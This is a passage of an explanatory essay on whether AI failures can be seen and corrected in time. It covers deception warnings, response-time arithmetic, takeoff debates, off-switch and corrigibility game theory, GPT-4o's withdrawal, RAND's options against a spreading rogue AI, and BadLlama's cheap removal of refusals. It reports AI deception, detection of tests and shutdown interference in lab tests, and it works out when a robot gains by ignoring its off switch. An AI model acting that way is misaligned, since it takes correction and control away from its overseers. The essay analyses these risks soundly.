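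Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2020 interview that if AI improves gradually, people should see many failed or minor attempts at deception before catastrophic ones (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to look as if it were holding an object when it wasn't. Children similarly lie long before they are good at it, and probably need practice to improve.

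Interviewer Howie Lempel asked whether AI systems might start lying only once they were confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel doubted this. Even if deception worked 90% of the time, he said, people would catch some cases once there were enough systems. At that rate, the chance that 50 independent attempts would all succeed is about 0.5%.

Garfinkel also objected that the treacherous turn may explain why tests would miss a dangerous system, but doesn't explain why anyone would have built a system that was both able and inclined to destroy the world. He accepted that his reply is weaker if progress is sudden, because there would then be fewer earlier systems to learn from and less time to study them.

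His reply also depends on the attempts being independent. A million copies of one model may all judge the same situations to be safe for deception. Recent models sometimes recognise when people are testing them, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But researchers discovered that models do this, and people discovered the AI incidents of 2026 while the damage was still limited. Both discoveries fit Garfinkel's prediction that clumsy misbehaviour comes first, but they can't show how much skilled deception went undiscovered.

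Catching a clumsy deception helps only if the correction makes the system honest. If a developer retrains a model until testers no longer catch it lying, the model may have stopped lying, or it may now lie only in ways they can't detect. The test results would look the same in either case. Uber's engineers faced a similar problem when they judged their correction mainly by the false alarms it removed.

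### Do warnings help without a theory?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people may see a warning and not know what it means. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Titan submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre hull fitted with sensors that were supposed to warn of damage.

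In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told managers that repeated dives could weaken the hull of the company's submersible, the Titan, and that the hull could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan came up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more deep dives without trouble. In June 2023, the Titan imploded and killed everyone aboard.

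Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls might have led OceanGate to heed the readings. They argue that AI researchers are in a worse position because nobody has a theory of how a system's aims will change as it becomes more capable. For instance, some AI systems have tried to kill their operators in controlled laboratory experiments, but researchers can't tell how much the systems were acting out a familiar story about AI and how much they were reasoning strategically.

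The Titan accident is only partly an example of missing theory. Lochridge and outside experts understood the danger well enough to warn OceanGate years earlier. The company could have stopped diving and inspected the hull without knowing exactly what the bang meant. Its managers had the authority to act but chose not to.

Soares made a stronger case for theory in the Clearer Thinking interview. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that the improvement in behaviour from GPT-3 to GPT-5 should give people hope, and Soares answered with a comparison to evolution. Someone watching early humans would have seen them having more children as they grew cleverer. This would have fitted the theory that humans cared about reproducing, but also, equally well, the theory that they cared about other things, such as sex and food, and would one day invent birth control. Similarly, he thinks one would expect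 helpful behaviour from today's AI whether or not developers have given it the right aims. Cases of odd behaviour are more informative, but an observer has to know which ones to look for.

Soares counts the odd cases as evidence that AI systems have unwanted drives. But one would also expect such cases if developers were still gradually getting better at training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to say in advance what each predicts, such as whether the odd cases will become rarer in situations developers never trained for.

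People have often corrected faults before they had a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers learned from early submarines, which often crashed, flooded or exploded. They are probably right that doctors who believed in the four humours could never have cured rabies. But Louis Pasteur needed only part of a theory to begin treating people with a rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone had identified the virus.

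Scurvy is a better test because doctors had almost no correct theory of it. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to pairs of sailors with the disease, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, more than a century before chemists identified vitamin C. But in the nineteenth century the navy switched to lime juice, which contained much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. Doctors knew that lemon juice worked but not why, so they didn't realise that lime juice was weaker.

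Scurvy made sailors visibly ill, new cases kept appearing for study, and when one remedy failed, another could be tried on other sailors. Developers have similar advantages with frequent AI faults that users can see, but not with a system that conceals its aims. Stelling and colleagues cite such concealment, along with the possibility of irreversible accidents, as reasons why AI companies may be unable to learn from accidents as other industries did.

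Even without a theory, a company could follow the rule that OceanGate lacked and stop whenever it saw a serious warning it couldn't explain. This would be expensive, because AI systems often behave in ways nobody can explain. Most of these warnings may be false alarms, in which case engineers who dismissed them all would usually be right. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being usually right isn't good enough when a single mistake could be fatal.

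## Would there be time to respond?

Even a harm that people notice may become serious before they can correct it. The see-and-respond strategy can prevent this only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to correct < time from the first sign to serious harm

The first sign is the earliest evidence that somebody could have seen, whether or not anybody did.

### How a danger grows during a delay

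Suppose criminals start using an AI model to break into company networks and carry out 100 break-ins in the first month. If the monthly number doubles every d months and a response takes L months to take effect, the number grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time.

If break-ins start at 100 a month and double every four months, an AI company that takes three months to respond will face about 170 a month. A government that takes 24 months to pass a law will face 6,400 a month. The government takes eight times as long as the company but faces a problem 38 times as large. A police unit that could have investigated 170 cases a month may be overwhelmed by 6,400.

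By the same formula, society has d × log₂ M months to respond if it can cope with M times the present number of break-ins. Coping with ten times as many gives it about 13 months, and it would have to cope with a hundred times as many to get another 13. Better monitoring that catches the problem at 50 break-ins a month instead of 100 gains only one doubling, or four months, so a government would gain more by cutting six months from its procedures.

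The four-month doubling comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2026. The doubling is in the length of tasks that AI can do, and nobody has shown that danger grows at the same rate. AISI used results from METR, a research non-profit that estimates "time horizons" for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI estimated that the time horizon for software tasks at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if it included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the newest models.

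AISI's own estimate for hacking tasks was 4.7 months in February 2026, down from eight months in November 2025. Two later models did better than either trend predicted. But AISI warned that its fitted curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could hardly show where those models would start to fail. METR has a similar problem and calls its newest measurements unreliable.

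Even a perfect measurement of task length would not measure danger. A model that can work alone for twice as long might not do twice as much damage. AISI's simulated company networks had no active defenders, but real companies can repair weaknesses while attackers improve. Danger could also grow faster than task length. If an attack has ten steps and the model always fails at the last one, a small improvement could turn a harmless attempt into a successful break-in.

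### Machines that act faster than people

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about response time long before modern AI. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might understand what it was doing only long after it had finished, when their criticism could no longer help. Similarly, a driver can hit a wall before he has time to react to seeing it.

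Wiener pointed out that having the power to stop a machine isn't enough, because an operator who gets information too slowly may not know when to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs.

A machine doesn't have to be very fast to outpace its owner. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Anyone could have counted the bottles as they piled up, but the owner learned about his customers too slowly to stop production in time.

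Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This is a good argument for prevention where nobody can interfere in time, but engineers can sometimes design systems to allow more time. A bank can hold large transfers for a day. A stock exchange can program its computers to halt trading when prices fall too far, so that the response is as fast as the trading. But the exchange must choose that rule before the crash, and the rule will only catch the kinds of trouble that somebody foresaw.

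AI companies could also struggle to respond if new systems arrive faster than people can learn from the old ones. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) found it plausible that AI systems would automate research, producing more and better AI systems that would do still more research. Such a loop could leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems.

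The lead author, Rohin Shah, said in 2019 that he expected people to see problems in advance and solve them. His 2025 paper still relies on fairly continuous progress, meaning that AI abilities will not leap ahead without a similar leap in computing power and research effort. Developers could then test their methods on each system and correct mistaken assumptions before the next. But the paper does not assume any limit on how fast progress happens in calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, each step might be as small as before, but developers would have a tenth of the time to study it.

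Shah and colleagues therefore reject see-and-respond for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly. They think developers have to work out their safeguards against such harms before any have occurred in real use.

One proposed remedy for lack of time is to have AI do more of the safety work. Suppose people need a month to notice a problem, a month to decide what to do and a month to correct it. If AI makes noticing and correcting the problem ten times faster, the response takes 1.2 months instead of three. The human decision still takes a month of that, so people could respond much faster only by handing over some of the decision too. They might reasonably hesitate to do so if the problem was that they could no longer trust their AI systems.

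### Gradual or sudden progress

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's change from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. As AI Impacts explains, Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Paul Christiano suggested instead calling a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff, output would grow much faster than people are used to.

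Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely because it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one. He expects many people to be using weaker systems that do a great deal of valuable work before anyone builds an AI that could overpower humanity. Those weaker systems will have failures that researchers can study.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thought they could learn more before then than Yudkowsky claimed. He also doubted that AI systems would conceal their abilities for long, because developers keep training them to do impressive things, and that training would select against any system that held back.

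Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but he doubts that their effects will be a scaled-down version of what comes later. Shortly before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, their reactor was almost able to sustain one, but it produced nothing like the same result.

He gives chimpanzees as another example. Their brains are about a third the size of human brains and work in much the same way, but chimpanzees have nothing close to a third of human technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change in design gave humans abilities in many fields at once, and AI developers might come across such a change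 too.

Christiano has the stronger argument about usefulness, because companies constantly measure it and work to improve it. His reply is weaker for abilities that nobody is deliberately measuring. Yudkowsky argues that a small improvement in concealment could set off a treacherous turn, because an AI that can hide only 95% of a harmful plan has reason to wait until it can hide all of it.

The AI incidents of 2026 fit Christiano's prediction that lesser failures come first, but Yudkowsky also allows for such failures. A better test would be whether a correction made to one system still worked on a much more capable successor.

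Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree less than their argument may suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the dispute, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He thinks AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to changing the world beyond recognition, with a real chance that it will take only months. He doesn't expect ordinary failures to force companies to solve alignment, because companies can sell valuable products without solving it. The response to COVID-19 further lowered his confidence that people would respond well to such a challenge.

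Gradual AI progress may still be too fast for existing institutions to adapt, although people sometimes take "gradual" to mean there will be time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is dangerous.

The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. If a government began drafting a law when AI reached 20% and finished 24 months later, AI could by then automate about 73% of the tasks even without a sudden jump, assuming that the share rose evenly.

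### How much AI has sped up AI research

For most of 2026, public evidence didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided evidence of such a doubling for at least one company.

METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Human researchers still controlled the work and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR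 saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

The result covers one company and one year, and the interval includes values well below a doubling, so it doesn't show that AI makes research twice as fast everywhere. In addition, benchmark scores measure ability rather than harm.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. The estimate came from informal polls and interviews, so people may have exaggerated. They may also have counted work that they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI, or spent much of the time they saved waiting for experiments to run. The Indian Express reported that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

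Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

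The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been one step up and otherwise no change. The faster trend became clear only when the unreleased models were included. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. By then, nearly a year had passed since October 2025, so a government that relied on public evidence would have taken most of a year to notice the acceleration.

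If progress keeps speeding up, the earlier calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes every doubling takes four months. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. During a 24-month response, the danger would grow about 400-fold instead of 64-fold.

AI might speed up the response as well. Christiano argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. In the formula, only the ratio of L to d matters, so if AI cut the doubling time from four months to two and the response from 24 months to 12, the danger would still grow 64-fold. If the response still took 24 months, the danger would grow 4,096-fold. Engineers may well find and repair faults twice as fast with AI's help. A legislature could use AI to draft a bill in an afternoon, but its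 members would still have to hold hearings, negotiate and vote.

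## Could a harmful AI be switched off?

At present, switching an AI system off looks easy. Large models run on specialised chips in data centres, and the owners know where those are. The chips need electricity, cooling, network connections and staff to replace failed parts, and people can withdraw any of these. A company can also close the program or block its users. The 35% of Field's respondents who agreed that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs were probably thinking of measures like these.

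In the BBC radio lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. Even if this worked, he said, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

An off switch can fail if the AI interferes with it, if copies of the AI are running elsewhere, or if nobody is willing to press it.

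### Why a system might resist

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do it if it's dead. Even a robot with no fear of death would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Russell defended this argument in a 2019 Facebook exchange, preserved in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. ("Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead a system to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.) He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

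Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, and it still would if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

The exchange began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article LeCun (2019) wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It argued that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. Russell's robot has no such instinct either, but LeCun thought the example was relevant only in a fantasy world. In his view, people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. He compared Russell's example to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would leave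 out the brakes.

A penalty for disabling the person can fix the toy problem. If designers subtract half a point, the robot scores higher by leaving the person alone unless the chance of interruption is above 50%. A penalty of more than one point removes the incentive entirely. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for any robot that wasn't all-powerful, since they might retaliate, and this risk also works like a penalty.

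But a penalty discourages only the behaviour it covers. The robot might lock the door instead of harming the person. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch rather than kill anyone, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions for designers to list them all.

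LeCun also observed that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good argument for giving AI systems tasks that end. The argument doesn't apply to a system that manages a company's computers or investments, because there is always more of that work to do.

Yann LeCun expected designers to correct whatever mistakes they made. His example was Facebook, where he was chief AI scientist. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Stuart Russell replied that the example proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. I think the example supports both of them. Facebook made a serious mistake and then changed the objective, which it could do because its software did nothing to protect the old one.

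LeCun thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives whenever bad effects appear. Updating objectives this way is close to the see-and-respond strategy. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective people could not change.

Some of LeCun's reassurance is out of date. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but companies now run AI agents that work for hours without help. Some AI models have also interfered with shutdown in laboratory tests, although their developers had not set out to give them a survival drive.

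Still, a proof about a robot that cares only about coffee doesn't establish how real systems will behave. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems meant to show that AI agents are likely to seek power face five challenges. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, took a position between LeCun and Russell. He thought it was reasonable to expect that people would learn to give AI the right objectives, but he didn't think it was certain. He warned that as systems grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less warning and less time to react.

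### The off-switch game

Designers might give a machine a reason to keep its off switch working, instead of penalising every form of resistance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies this possibility with a simple model.

A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It wants to do what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Someone who knows U and always chooses well will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, the robot compares:

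value of acting = E[U]

value of letting the person decide = E[max(U, 0)]

The second value can never be lower, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

For instance, suppose the robot assigns a 90% probability to the action being worth +10 and a 10% probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot lets the person decide, the person will switch it off in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Disabling the off switch would therefore lower the expected value by 2.

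But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case is true, deferring is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e. This is less than 7 when e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Above that error rate, even a robot that is trying to help would do better to ignore the person.

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it will tolerate:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring is no worse |
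|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by asking a person first. Asking is worth the same as acting if the person never makes mistakes, and less if they sometimes do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a more realistic person, who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then:

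Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices depend strongly on whether the action is good. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. The robot gains by deferring when the first term is larger.

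This result assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, which they often won't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed that assumption and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on just five statistics.

A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But a machine that knew far more than its operators might come to treat them like the toddler. The robot in the first row of the table would stop obeying its operators if it judged that they were wrong a quarter of the time.

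Lacking information can have the same effect as making an error. Suppose an AI system running a power station detects a stuck valve and is about to take an unusual but correct step. An operator who can't see the valve may sensibly decide to stop the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who don't have all the relevant information.

The original model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it can find out some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could discover U without help would expect 9 points, while one that relied on a fallible person would expect 9 − 11e.

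Designers can't solve these problems by making machines very unsure, because a machine that knows almost nothing about what people want isn't very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that programmers can misdescribe what a machine should be unsure about, and that this can remove its reason to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a method in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.) Suppose programmers tell the robot that its action is worth either +2 or +10, and leave out the possibility of −20. The robot is still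 uncertain, but it believes the action must be good, so when the person reaches for the switch, it can only conclude that the person is making a mistake.

This is a serious objection to relying on correction, because the switch would fail when the programmers had made an error and somebody needed to use it. Carey argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Engineers can check a small module much more thoroughly than everything a machine believes about human values. But Carey also found problems with simple ways to guarantee this obedience.

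A machine may not learn what a person wants by watching them, even if the person never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the same action is best for either of two goals, a machine that watches the person take it may never become sure which goal the person has. For example, a cook who puts water on to boil may want pasta or tea. The paper studies a remedy in which the person chooses actions partly to teach the machine, and the machine interprets them as lessons.

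### Building a system that accepts correction

Researchers call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even when resisting might serve its goals better. The definition comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Corrigibility includes shutting down on command and letting people change the system's goals.

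*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system with an employee who ignores criticism. An employer can usually fire such a person, but a crafty enough employee might use legal technicalities or manipulate colleagues to keep the job, and cause the company a great deal of trouble.

Corrigibility is easy to describe but hard to turn into a goal. The obvious method is to reward a system for shutting down when told to. Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 points for delivering coffee. If it gets 5 points for shutting down, it still has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If it gets 15, it has a reason to make someone press the switch, perhaps by frightening them.

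Soares and his colleagues tried setting the two rewards equal, so that the system would be indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to break the switch, but also no reason to report that it is broken. If maintaining the switch took even a little time, the robot would let it decay.

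To keep this balance, the reward for shutting down must change with the value of carrying on, which falls if the coffee machine breaks and rises if ten more people want coffee. If the robot writes a program to do part of its work, that program must also accept shutdown. Otherwise, it could keep running after people switch off the robot.

The off-switch game avoids the need for this exact balance, because the robot values the person's decision as information. But this works only while the robot expects the person to choose well. Operators most need a system to accept correction when it is confident in wrong beliefs, which is also when the robot in the game has the least reason to defer.

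### When people want the system back

Most AI systems in use today can't stop a determined company from withdrawing them. Their users sometimes can.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. The old models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the nearest new equivalent. This showed that OpenAI was technically able to withdraw a model from a service with about 700 million weekly users.

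The decision to remove GPT-4o lasted about a day. Willison quoted a Reddit user who relied on the model for creative work and emotional nuance. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, the change broke some people's carefully built workflows, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that it was back for all paying users by 12 August and that Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

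OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, and users might have accepted its loss more readily if it had. But the week before the removal, the company had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so some of the people most upset to lose it may have been among those it could harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison described, pointed out that suddenly taking the model away from someone who relied on it for advice could also be harmful.

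OpenAI (2026) announced a second attempt to remove GPT-4o on 29 January. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, and the company had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after the first attempt. A few days earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to replace it themselves.

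Even retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not switch it off. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* stated that the retired models would remain available through the API, which lets other companies' software use them.

A system is even harder to shut down when essential services depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to schedule operations, order drugs and read scans, and an engineer sees a warning sign that proves serious one time in twenty. On average, switching the model off is worthwhile only if the harm this would prevent in a serious case is more than twenty times the harm caused by doing without the model. The hospital can reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping a second system or staff who can do the work by hand, but it has to arrange this before the warning.

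### Stopping copies everywhere

A company can stop every copy of a model that it runs itself, even across several data centres, but it can't stop copies of an open-weights model on other people's computers. It would also struggle to stop a system that had copied itself to machines outside the company's control. According to an article in Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, and stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

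In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered a scenario in which an AI outside human control had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic danger. He assessed whether three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice would work against it.

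The most violent option was to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside them, perhaps including the computers in large data centres. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

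Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but its designers built it to survive failures. One method would be to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers hold copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without the names.

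The government could instead order the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thought disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This would slow the AI's spread but not remove it from the computers it had already reached, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

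The last measure was to send other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would use up the computing power it needed, while others would find and delete its copies. LeCun had made a similar proposal in the 2019 exchange. He claimed that a machine designed only to neutralise a dangerous AI would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

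Vermeer was much less sure. To keep up with an unrestricted opponent, a hunting program might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. He thought such programs were more likely to work than the other measures, but still highly speculative.

Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to reliably stop an AI that had spread worldwide, and that people should make sure they never have to try. He did not estimate how likely such a spread was. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which he thought would probably be better if people knew where the AI was running. His conclusion therefore applies to an AI that has already spread, and an off switch could still work if someone used it early enough.

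Somebody would also need the authority to switch the AI off. One company may develop a model, another may own the data centre, and a third may use the model in a service it sells to hospitals in several countries. The data centre's owner could cut the power but might not know that the model was dangerous, while the developer might know but have no right to shut down the data centre. A proposed legal power to halt AI development would settle some of these questions of authority within one country, but not across borders.

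A government might first have to find out whose system it was dealing with. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a committee of senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to attribute the attack correctly before they could shape an international response. If the officials blamed a foreign government for an attack that no government had ordered, they might retaliate against the country whose help they needed to switch the agents off.

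## What if a failure cannot be undone?

Switching an AI system off stops it from doing more harm but doesn't repair the harm it has already done. People can safely leave a harm to be corrected later only if they can repair most of the damage or withstand it.

### Harms that people can and can't undo

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, call a decision irreversible if reversing it would be very costly in physical, strategic, legal, financial or political terms. Their examples include using military force, selling off valuable assets and releasing code that spreads by itself. This definition is looser than the strict sense of irreversible harm, but it covers the many harms that people can only partly undo. For example, a court can overturn a conviction that rested on an AI system's mistake, but it can't give back the years the prisoner lost.

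A bad update, like the online shop's, is usually the easiest AI failure to undo. But if a chatbot gave bad medical advice for a week, restoring the old version would not help a patient who had already stopped taking a necessary medicine.

Leaked data may be harder to deal with. A patient's medical history can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

Model weights are harder still to take back once they are public, even if the developer did not choose to publish them. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep them and share them again.

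A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but users can train the refusals away. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Published weights can't be recalled, but the harm they cause need not be permanent, because defenders can study the same model that attackers use. If it is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, companies can run it on their own programs and repair what it finds. This helps much less against a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software repair. Publication also has real benefits, such as letting outside researchers examine a model and small firms use it cheaply. A developer that holds the weights back for six months of testing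 gives up six months of those benefits but can still publish afterwards, while one that publishes first can't reverse the decision.

Nobody can undo a death, but others can learn from it. After a fatal plane crash, investigators may find a fault, and fixing it can save passengers on later flights. In such cases the see-and-respond strategy still works for society, though it comes too late for the victims.

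A lasting loss of human control would remove people's ability to make corrections. Governments that had lost control of their armies, power stations and computers to an AI system might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to fix it.

### Errors that leave nobody to learn

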